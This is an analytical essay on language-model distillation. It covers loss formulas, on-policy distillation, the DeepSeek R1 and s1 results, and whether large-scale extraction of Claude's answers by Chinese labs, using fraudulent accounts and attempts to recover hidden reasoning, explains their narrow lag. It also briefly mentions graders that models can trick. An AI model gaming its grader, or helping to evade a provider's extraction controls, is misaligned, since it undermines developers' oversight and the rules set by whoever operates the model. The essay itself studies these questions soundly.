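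The probabilities a model gives to wrong answers carry information about which things resemble each other. An image model is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. A student model that learns to match these probabilities learns something about those resemblances that it could not get from the label "BMW" alone.

A language model computes a raw score z for each possible next word (strictly, each token) and converts the scores into probabilities:

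probability of word i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ sum over all words j of exp(zⱼ / T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even. The student's loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −T² × sum over all words i of pᵢ × log qᵢ

where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's, both at temperature T. The factor T² is there because a higher temperature would otherwise weaken the training signal. Developers often add a second, smaller term that rewards the student for giving the correct answer.

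In this invented example, the text so far is "The cat slept on the" and only three next words are possible. The student ranks the most likely word correctly but puts the other two in the wrong order.

| Next word | Teacher, T = 1 | Student, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 91% | 91% | 70% | 70% |
| bed | 7% | 2% | 20% | 10% |
| moon | 2% | 7% | 10% | 20% |

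At a temperature of 1, the student's loss is 0.43, compared with 0.35 for a student that matches the teacher exactly. At a temperature of 2, the losses are 3.48 and 3.21. The same mistake therefore adds about 0.08 to the loss at the lower temperature and 0.28 at the higher one, so training at the higher temperature puts more weight on correcting it.

Hinton and colleagues tried this on a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test, and a smaller one made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74.

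They then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student still recognised 87% of the 3s in the test, presumably because it had learned from the teacher's probabilities which other digits looked a little like a 3. Most of its remaining errors came from answering "3" too rarely. After the researchers corrected this by adjusting a single number, it recognised 98.6%. They chose the adjustment that gave the best test results, which inflates the 98.6% figure, but even 87% is high for a digit the student had never seen.

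### Learning from text alone

A developer that sees only a closed model's text trains the student to predict that text, one token at a time, much as in pre-training:

loss = −sum over positions t of log q(yₜ given the question and y₁ to yₜ₋₁)

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer. The formula contains no p, because the developer knows which token the teacher produced but not how likely the alternatives were.

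In the example, the teacher will usually produce "sofa". The loss is then 0.10 both for the student that matches the teacher and for the one that confuses "bed" with "moon", so this answer doesn't correct the mistake. Over many samples, the average loss would equal the full loss at a temperature of 1. But "moon" comes up only about once in 54 tries, and a real model chooses among many thousands of tokens in contexts that rarely repeat, so in practice the student gets one draw from each set of probabilities.

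Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" is a better name for this kind of training, since the services don't reveal what distillation in its original sense needs. Much of the work involves using a strong model to clean up and rewrite data developers already have, which is less direct than copying its answers. They may process a great deal of text to get a small amount worth training on.

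### Grading the student's own attempts

Both methods have a weakness when the answers are long. The student is trained to continue the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own. An early mistake can put it in a situation that never came up in training, where it is likely to make another. *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026) calls this compounding error.

On-policy distillation avoids the problem by having the student write the answers. The teacher then computes how likely it would have been to choose each token the student wrote, and the developer trains the student to reduce

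loss = average over the student's own tokens of (log q − log p)

If the student in the example writes "moon", it gets a penalty of 1.4, because it gave the word four times the probability that the teacher did. If it writes "bed", it gets a reward of the same size.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* presents the method as a combination of reinforcement learning and ordinary distillation. The student learns from its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, but gets feedback on every token, as in ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning may give only one score for a whole answer, so the extra feedback can save a lot of compute. McKay reports in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* that the company's model reached 70% on a mathematics contest after 1,800 chip-hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning.

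A student can outperform its teacher. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), the teacher and student had the same design and size, but only the teacher had trained on a set of school mathematics problems. Before distillation, the teacher solved 20.5% of the test problems and the student 14.4%. After distillation, the student solved more than the teacher.

To distill this way, a developer has to run the teacher on the student's text and read the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token. It can do this with its own models or any open-weight model. With another company's closed model, it can usually only ask for a grade or a comment, which gives the student much less information about each token. So the most efficient kind of distillation works best between a company's own models, or between followers that publish their weights.

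### From copied style to copied reasoning

In 2023 many people believed cheap copies of ChatGPT were nearly as good as the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, many of them from conversations users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

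On a test of factual questions, however, training on the broad mix of conversations lowered the 13-billion-weight model's score from 20% to 15%. Training instead on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test raised it to 27%, close to ChatGPT's own 31%.

The copies had picked up ChatGPT's style. The share of their answers in an authoritative tone, for example, rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers often failed to notice when a confident answer was wrong. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, and that developers would gain more from improving base models than from more imitation.

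This result is now mostly of historical interest. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 and several smaller student models, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how it trained the students. DeepSeek collected about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each. Around 600,000 of them were reasoning problems with full working. DeepSeek had an earlier version of R1 try each problem several times and kept only the correct attempts. It then trained existing Qwen and Llama models on these examples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

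The table gives the Qwen students' results in percent. AIME is an American mathematics contest for strong school students, MATH-500 is a set of easier contest problems, GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
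| 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (for comparison) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best-known models, at contest mathematics, but it did much worse on the science questions and at programming.

These figures allow a rough test of whether a student improves only on what it has copied. Three-quarters of DeepSeek's examples were mathematics or code, and only about 1% came from science and engineering. Before distillation, a closely related 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored 26.7% on AIME and 49.0% on GPQA Diamond. Distillation therefore closed about 86% of the gap to R1 in mathematics and 58% in science. The large gain in science, which the student had barely practised, fits the erosion view, but the student closed less of the gap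 there than in mathematics, as the know-how view predicts.

DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-weight base model. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model, and it did worse on the other three tests too. For a model of this size, learning from a stronger model's reasoning worked better than reinforcement learning alone. But the comparison leaves out the cost of producing R1, which a follower avoids only if another developer has already paid for a stronger model.

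A student model may need few examples. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop made it reason for longer and raised the score to 56.7%. The Gemini model scored 60.0%.

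The choice of examples mattered a lot. The researchers picked 1,000 problems from a set of 59,000 for being difficult, varied and well presented. Training on all 59,000 gave a score of 53.3%, only one more correct answer on a 30-problem test than training on the chosen 1,000. Training on a random 1,000 gave 36.7%. Only about half of the chosen solutions were correct, so the student model seems to have learned a way of working more than a set of answers.

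Muennighoff and colleagues think the model had already learned to reason in pre-training, and that their 1,000 examples only activated this ability. Gudibande and colleagues said something similar two years earlier, but base models had improved so much since then that there was far more to activate. If that is right, distillation helps a follower with a good base model much more than a newcomer without one.

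Activation is probably not the full explanation, since DeepSeek's student of the same size scored 72.6% after training on 800 times as many examples. But the two experiments used different teachers, so the extra data may not explain all of the difference.

Distillation was the first of several steps in training the Olmo 3 reasoning model. Ettinger and colleagues trained it on machine-written solutions, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. The model improved at every stage, and a longer run of reinforcement learning improved the 32-billion-parameter version further.

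Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, says the first stage used about 20 billion tokens and the project spent millions of chip-hours producing synthetic data. The training itself took about 1.4 million chip-hours. The comparison is loose because the chips were not all of the same kind, but it shows that producing good synthetic data can take a lot of computing even when the model that generates it is free to download.

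### When a better teacher makes a worse student

The most systematic experiments come from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained students and teachers of between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens, always giving the student the teacher's full probabilities. Their results fit an equation of this form:

student's loss = teacher's loss + what the student fails to imitate

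The second part shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text, but it grows as the teacher improves. Past some point, this growth outweighs the benefit of a better teacher, and improving the teacher further makes the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. It depends on how well each model can learn, not just on their sizes.

"Distillation Scaling Laws" also compares distillation with training the student directly. Direct training is better if the developer would have to train a teacher just to produce one student. If the teacher already exists, distillation is more efficient up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the size of the student. Beyond that amount, direct training does just as well.

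A follower that learns from a leader's model is in a favourable position because it pays only to run the teacher, not to train it. These experiments suggest that distillation is a shortcut to a level the student could reach on its own with enough data and compute. But they concern pre-training with the teacher's full output probabilities, while a follower usually has only the teacher's text and uses it in later stages of training.

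More recent work shows that a teacher's similarity to the student can matter more than its strength. *MOPD* (2026) describes a way to distil several specialist models into one. With this method, MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion weights, matched or beat the specialists on most benchmarks. In a smaller experiment, the researchers replaced the mathematics teacher, which came from the same original model as the student, with a stronger outside model. The student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 65.3% to 51.6%, and training became unstable.

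*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 combined more than ten teachers in a similar way. A company's own specialist models are therefore better teachers than a rival's model, at least for merging skills the company has already developed.

A close match between teacher and student does not guarantee that training will help. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) used a model as its own teacher, but let the teacher see the solution to each problem. Accuracy on hard mathematics contests fell by up to 17% in relative terms across the five reasoning models they tested.

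Lambert says that researchers have seen many cases where a particular teacher's answers unexpectedly made a student worse, and that fitting such data into a training process is a research problem. A follower therefore needs some know-how to benefit from a leader's answers, and can't make up for a lack of it by buying more answers.

### Small students and hidden reasoning

Small student models have improved a great deal since R1, but unevenly. Raschka's *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* discusses a 3-billion-weight model that scores 94.3% on AIME 2026 but 70.2% on GPQA Diamond, where several larger models score above 80%. Its developers didn't train it to use tools or work as a programming agent. They combined reinforcement learning with self-distillation and didn't test every step separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

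The scores may be uneven because contest problems mainly require reasoning, whereas the science questions also require a lot of knowledge, which a small model has less room to store. A follower that wants to match the frontier in every area can use a larger student, but it has to pay to pre-train one.

Leading companies can also make distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning. OpenAI never showed users the full reasoning of its o1 models. Google at first showed Gemini's reasoning, which made s1 possible, but later hid it. Lambert thinks Google probably did so for fear of distillation.

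*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why the hidden reasoning is valuable. It analyses an idealised problem in which a model has to recognise dead ends and go back. A model trained with reinforcement learning learns to do this efficiently, and a student trained on its full reasoning becomes about as efficient. A model trained only on demonstrations that don't show this backtracking can need exponentially more computation to find an answer. Finished answers leave out the dead ends, so a student trained only on them gets no examples of how to get out of one.

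Hiding a model's reasoning mainly protects abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. Muennighoff and colleagues soon replaced Gemini's reasoning with reasoning from R1, which anyone could download and run, and trained a better student model.

### What a follower has to learn by trial and error

Lambert argues that distillation matters less now that the best models depend on large-scale reinforcement learning. This training rewards a model's own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace them because they may consist of steps that the model being trained would rarely take. Generating the attempts uses most of the compute, and a developer trying to catch up has to pay for it.

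R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce large gains without a teacher. DeepSeek gave its base model no demonstrations of reasoning and rewarded it only for correct answers in the required format. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, almost as high as R1's. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand demonstrations.

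A few distilled answers can get a model started on reinforcement learning, where a model that never solves a problem gets no reward and learns nothing from it. A developer can instead have the model try each problem many times and train it on the best attempts, which takes more compute but no teacher. Another model's answers don't solve the harder problems of building varied practice environments, writing graders that the model cannot trick, and keeping a large training run stable.

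Microsoft AI (2026) has shown that a strong model can be trained without a rival's answers. It says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch without distilling any other company's model, and reports 97.0% on AIME 2025. Machine-written reasoning is now so common on the web that some may have entered the training data anyway. Microsoft also has far more money and compute than most followers.

One good objection to Lambert's argument is that distillation easily beat reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's own comparison on a 32-billion-weight model. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that early attempts at reinforcement learning on even smaller models brought no meaningful improvement. Reinforcement learning seems to work best in large models that are already capable, so Lambert's argument is stronger for companies near the frontier than for everyone else.

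The other objection is that reinforcement learning was once fairly cheap. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost of training R1-Zero and R1 at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, excluding the base model and earlier experiments. A follower could easily have afforded that. Developers have since expanded this stage considerably, as Moonshot says it did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so cost is now a bigger obstacle. Even so, several followers have evidently learned to do reinforcement learning well, which Lambert thinks is clear from the Chinese companies' published research.

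### How much compute distillation saves

Anson Ho of Epoch AI bases his guess of a several-fold saving, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it, on evidence that he calls "patchy". Each piece of it measures something different:

- R1's students matched models with several times more pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond, and with hundreds of times more or better on MATH. A saving that varies so much between two tests says little about general ability.
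- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Ho treats six as an upper limit for this case.
- OpenAI's "mini" models run fast enough that they may have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the small models do quite a bit worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require a lot of knowledge.

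The first item is measured in compute, the second in tokens and the third in weights, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. The third is also a poor guide to what a rival can achieve, because OpenAI has full access to its own teacher models. The R1 case is more relevant than Ho realised. He writes in a note that the students had access to the teacher's probabilities, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes ordinary training on text, which is also what a customer of a closed model would have to do. But the customer would not have the teacher's full reasoning.

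The lag that distillation could explain depends heavily on how much compute it saves. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a tenfold compute gap means a one-year lag. A threefold saving would cut that lag to about six months, and a fivefold saving would cut it to less than four. Measured lags since 2025 mostly lie between four and seven months, so Ho's "several-fold" is too vague to show whether distillation explains nearly all of the catching up or whether other causes explain a large part of it.

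## Whether distillation is what keeps followers close

Ho estimates what distillation can do. Another approach is to ask how much followers have distilled the leaders' models, and whether the companies that distilled most came closest to the frontier. Most of the publicly available figures come from Anthropic.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic attributed most of the 16 million exchanges it reported in February 2026 to MiniMax (over 13 million), with over 3.4 million from Moonshot and over 150,000 from DeepSeek. MiniMax mainly targeted Claude's skill at programming and using tools. Moonshot also targeted those skills, along with data analysis, computer use and vision. DeepSeek collected Claude's reasoning, had it grade answers, and asked it to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship.

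On 10 June Anthropic wrote to two US senators about a larger campaign. It accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), which carried Reuters' story on the letter. By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies, including Zhipu and Xiaomi, of distilling Claude. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges, which may include those in the June letter.

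These are Anthropic's own counts. SCSP, an American think tank, favours stronger protection for US models, but its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* still labels the February and June figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified, and notes that they are minimums and cover different periods. Anthropic says it traced each of the February campaigns with high confidence, in Moonshot's case because details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders cannot check this without Anthropic's records. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts OpenAI's and Google's reports of similar attempts on their own models, but both, like Anthropic, compete with the Chinese companies.

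Alibaba did not reply to Reuters or to the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, before either published. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He attributed the accusation to anxiety about losing technological dominance and said the whole industry uses distillation, but neither point contradicts Anthropic's counts.

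### What the exchanges amount to

In Interconnects, Lambert converted the February counts into tokens by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, that gives:

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

Lambert rounds this to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. The first stage of Olmo 3's post-training used about 20 billion. The table uses the same assumption for each company, including Alibaba, whose campaign came to light after he wrote.

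| Company | Exchanges | Tokens | Compared with Olmo 3's 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | 0.08 to 0.19 times |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 1.7 to 4.3 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 6.5 to 16 times |
| Alibaba (June letter) | 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion | 14 to 36 times |

Lambert thinks a developer could reasonably use ten times as much data as Olmo 3 did. MiniMax could have collected that much from Claude alone.

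He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next large model and were probably the work of a small team. That may be too dismissive, since the s1 project greatly improved a model's mathematics with only 1,000 well-chosen examples. But in some of the exchanges, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers, which produces little text to imitate. If a developer has Claude grade 16 attempts at each problem, 150,000 grades cover fewer than 10,000 problems, which is enough to test an idea or improve a narrow skill.

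MiniMax's thirteen million exchanges with Claude suggest that it regularly used Claude to make its models. Anthropic reports that when it released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently thought it was worth switching to the newest model, but we can't tell from this how much its own model gained.

The token figures probably overstate the amount of training data. A programming agent works in many small steps, and each request may repeat much of the earlier conversation. If a typical task took 50 steps, 13 million exchanges would cover only 260,000 tasks. Developers also discard much of what they collect. If Moonshot and MiniMax kept a tenth of their tokens, they would have had 16 to 41 billion between them, or about one to two Olmo datasets.

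The counts are also a poor predictor of which followers were closest to the frontier. In January 2026, DeepSeek and then Moonshot had the best open-weight model on the ECI, although MiniMax had the largest count of the three. This is only a rough check, because Anthropic can count only the Claude use it detects, and a company may have learned from other American models.

### The main cause, or one of several

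A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both views come from unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

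DeepSeek took about 14 months to match GPT-4, and open-weight models have lately trailed by about six months, so the lag has shrunk by roughly eight months. For the official to be right that distillation is the main cause, it would have to account for more than four of those months. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows about 2.2-fold in four months, so distillation would have to more than double what followers get from their compute.

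Ho's guess of a several-fold saving would be enough to explain why the gap narrowed. However, some developers were already training on ChatGPT's answers in 2023, so distillation can explain the narrowing only to the extent that its benefit has grown since then. Nobody has measured that growth. A Just Security article that calls for sanctions on the companies involved concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model.

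Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents and trained a smaller model on those plans.

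The documents leave little doubt that Chinese researchers routinely learn from American models, but they are much weaker evidence about distillation at the frontier. These examples involve a small dataset or small student models, and GPT-4o was far from the best available teacher by February 2026. In its documents, the government encourages distillation partly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, a different aim from matching Claude, and does not tell companies to distil American models.

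The White House had described the effect differently in an April memorandum. It accused entities based in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. But it said the resulting models lack the full performance of the original and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks (quoted in Lebovic, 2026, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*). If so, distillation has narrowed the measured gap more than the real one. The longer lag on private benchmarks gives this some support.

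Lebovic thinks the White House's claim had recently become outdated. He tested models on ten private hacking scenarios, in which they had to find and exploit vulnerabilities that were not public, including one at a major American bank. Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus both did better than Claude Opus 4.6, the model from which GLM 5.1 was allegedly distilled. An earlier large Qwen model had done far worse on the same scenarios, despite good scores on public benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still outperformed GLM 5.1.

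The test has only ten scenarios, and the choice of Opus 4.6 as the teacher is based on allegations. But a student that beats its teacher must have gained some of its ability elsewhere, perhaps from other teachers or from its own reinforcement learning.

The timing doesn't show whether distillation keeps followers close, either. In the ECI chart that SCSP uses, the gap between American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came well before Alibaba's alleged campaign. But some distillation may have happened earlier, since Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineering has made real gains, and that benchmark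 scores cannot separate these from the effects of distillation.

Chinese critics give those gains more weight. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that training on a rival's answers cannot transfer a network design or an efficient way of running a model, and credits DeepSeek with important work on both. This is a good argument against the idea that Chinese companies only copy. It doesn't show that they would have come as close to the leaders without copying, because a well-designed model can also benefit from training on a stronger model's answers.

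According to the article, Americans also build on Chinese models. The coding company Cursor based its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which accounted for about a quarter of the total compute. Cursor started from published weights, so this was not distillation, but it shows that knowledge also moves from Chinese developers to American ones.

In *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (2026), the investor Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs, describes distillation as a quick fix for a shortage of good data. American developers can buy data from companies that pay professionals to write and check it, but China has no comparable industry. Xu argues that independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore depend on distillation most, while labs inside large technology companies can use data from other parts of the business. He expects that ending distillation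 would set some labs back only temporarily, because Chinese suppliers would meet the demand for data.

Xu published this in mid-June and noted that Anthropic had not publicly caught any of the labs inside large companies. Within ten days, news came out of the letter about Alibaba, which gave a larger count than those of the three independent companies combined. That weakens the division he drew, though a company can use distillation heavily without needing it. If he is right about the shortage, distillation mainly saves followers money and time in obtaining data.

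### Kimi K3 and the answers Claude does not give

A better test would compare skills that followers can learn from a leader's answers with skills the leader withholds. Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched in mid-July 2026, allows roughly this comparison, because Anthropic blocks requests for help with advanced hacking.

The dispute over K3 began on 22 July, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) notes that Kratsios gave no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into K3, and that researchers disagreed about whether the timing made that possible. *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026) reports that China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had progressed independently.

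*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports a reply from Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who said that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record. Other researchers complained about the lack of evidence for the claims.

Xian's dates leave out a few days in June when Fable 5 was available, before Anthropic disabled it worldwide because of a US government restriction on 12 June. Even with those days, Moonshot could hardly have trained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch, but it would have had time to collect Fable 5's answers for a last round of post-training. Fable 5 may therefore have improved K3, but it is very unlikely to account for most of what K3 can do. Older Claude models were available for longer.

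Kratsios also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If the accusation is true, extra compute explains some of K3's performance, which leaves less for distillation to explain.

K3 came close to the frontier on general tests. SCSP gives its ECI score as 158, compared with 163 for Fable 5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testers, reports a much larger gap in hacking. One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The other was the simulated company network that AISI had used before.

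| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into the most severe kind of attack | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but ordinary customers get the models with safeguards on. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that these safeguards may explain K3's uneven results. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, it would have had plenty of examples of programming and general knowledge but few of advanced hacking, because Claude refuses those requests. K3 would then do well in the first two areas but badly at hacking.

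This explanation fits the results, but so do several others. The comparison group consisted of the American models best at hacking rather than the best overall. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had also made unusually large gains in April, only three months before K3 came out, so a follower that usually trails by four to seven months would still have been behind, whatever it had trained on.

Long and difficult attacks may also just be harder to learn. K3 could have failed the last stage of ExploitBench because nobody had shown it how to finish an attack, or because it was generally weaker than the leading models. It completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models completed it in six or seven. So K3 had the necessary skills at least some of the time, and part of its problem was reliability.

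A developer can also decide how much to train a model to hack, as Moonshot later did by filtering the training data for K3.1 Pro. K3's weakness at hacking might reflect Moonshot's priorities more than the limits of its teacher model. The evidence for that weakness is thin, because the testers could run only some of their tests and based their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

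Later Chinese models are the strongest evidence against reading too much into K3. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 soon proved strong at building exploits, so Anthropic's blocks evidently did not stop Zhipu from developing that ability. Zhipu may have used reinforcement learning, since a computer can check whether an attack works, as it can check a program. Training in ordinary programming may also carry over to hacking, or Zhipu might have obtained some examples from a leading model despite the blocks.

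GLM-5.3's cyber lag of six to seven months was near the upper end of the general range. If followers could learn hacking only from a leader's answers, we would expect blocking those answers to cause a much longer delay. The blocking may have delayed followers by a few months, but we can't tell from K3's scores alone.

### Whether countermeasures work

Many leaders already hide their models' reasoning, which is one of several ways to make distillation harder. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot both tried to recover Claude's reasoning, which suggests that finished answers alone were not enough for them. An explanation written afterwards may also differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, so hiding the original probably lowers the quality of what followers can collect, though how much this slows them is unknown.

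Detection can at least uncover campaigns. Anthropic looks for unusual patterns of requests across accounts, and found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Fudan University cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, by early April. Anthropic's counts still rose, from 16 million for three companies in February to 28.8 million for Alibaba alone in June and 151 million for a single operation in September. One would expect the counts to fall if the sharing had discouraged distillation, but better detection could also have produced the increase, because they include only what Anthropic found.

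Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and has tightened its checks on some kinds of customers. The June restrictions went much further, cutting off everyone's access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks. K3 still came out two weeks after access returned. A short interruption therefore seems to have little effect on a follower whose model is nearly finished, but we can infer less from this case about the effect of losing access for a year.

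Anthropic is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers. This is hard because a clear, correct solution is useful both to customers and to anyone training a model on it. A follower that loses access to one teacher model can also switch to another, including open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

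Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to stop distillation completely, and that limits on chip sales would have a larger effect. He sees buying a leader's answers as a way to get more compute without owning more chips. Just Security also doubts that technical defences are enough, though its reason is that companies that get caught face few penalties. It proposes trade restrictions first, then financial sanctions if the behaviour continues. These measures might discourage some companies, but the proposal includes no estimate of how much longer leads would last.

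### What data would settle the question

The accused companies could provide the best evidence. Moonshot, for example, could post-train two copies of the same base model and leave every answer from an American model out of one copy's data. If both copies used the same total compute, including any used to replace the missing data, the difference in their scores would show how much distillation had helped. An open project such as Olmo could run the same experiment with a teacher model whose owner permits distillation, but the result might not hold for a much larger model.

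Anthropic could also publish its records of when each campaign began, how much text it involved and when Anthropic closed the accounts. Researchers could then check whether companies that lost access fell further behind than those that kept it, especially at the skills they had been trying to copy. They would need data on several companies and releases, because the lag varies so much from one model to the next.

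The K3 comparison would also be more convincing with better controls. Testers could pair tasks that take human experts about the same time, one that leading models help with and one that they refuse. They could then give both tasks to suspected distillers' models and to a model whose developer says it used no rival's answers, such as Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. If only the suspected distillers' models did much worse on the refused tasks, that would strongly support The Decoder's explanation. If Microsoft's model had the same weakness, the refused tasks would probably just be harder to learn.

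## How long unwritten know-how takes to rebuild in AI

A follower can't learn how to keep a large training run going from the outputs of a leader's model. If that skill took years to acquire, leads should last much longer than the four to seven months found in most measurements. The time a follower took to complete a past replication is an upper limit on how long missing know-how can have delayed it.

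| Original result | Follower | Time taken | What the follower had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | Gopher (DeepMind) | 7 months | A detailed paper, experienced staff and plenty of compute |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B (Meta) | 23 months | The same paper, open-source software and newer chips |
| AlphaFold 2 (Google DeepMind) | A near-copy by academics | Within 7 months | Limited public information |
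| o1-preview (OpenAI, September 2024) | R1 (DeepSeek) | 4 months | No recipe, but its own base model and training method |

The slowest of these followers had some of the best instructions, so missing information is unlikely to explain most of its delay.

### GPT-3 and the two years to OPT-175B

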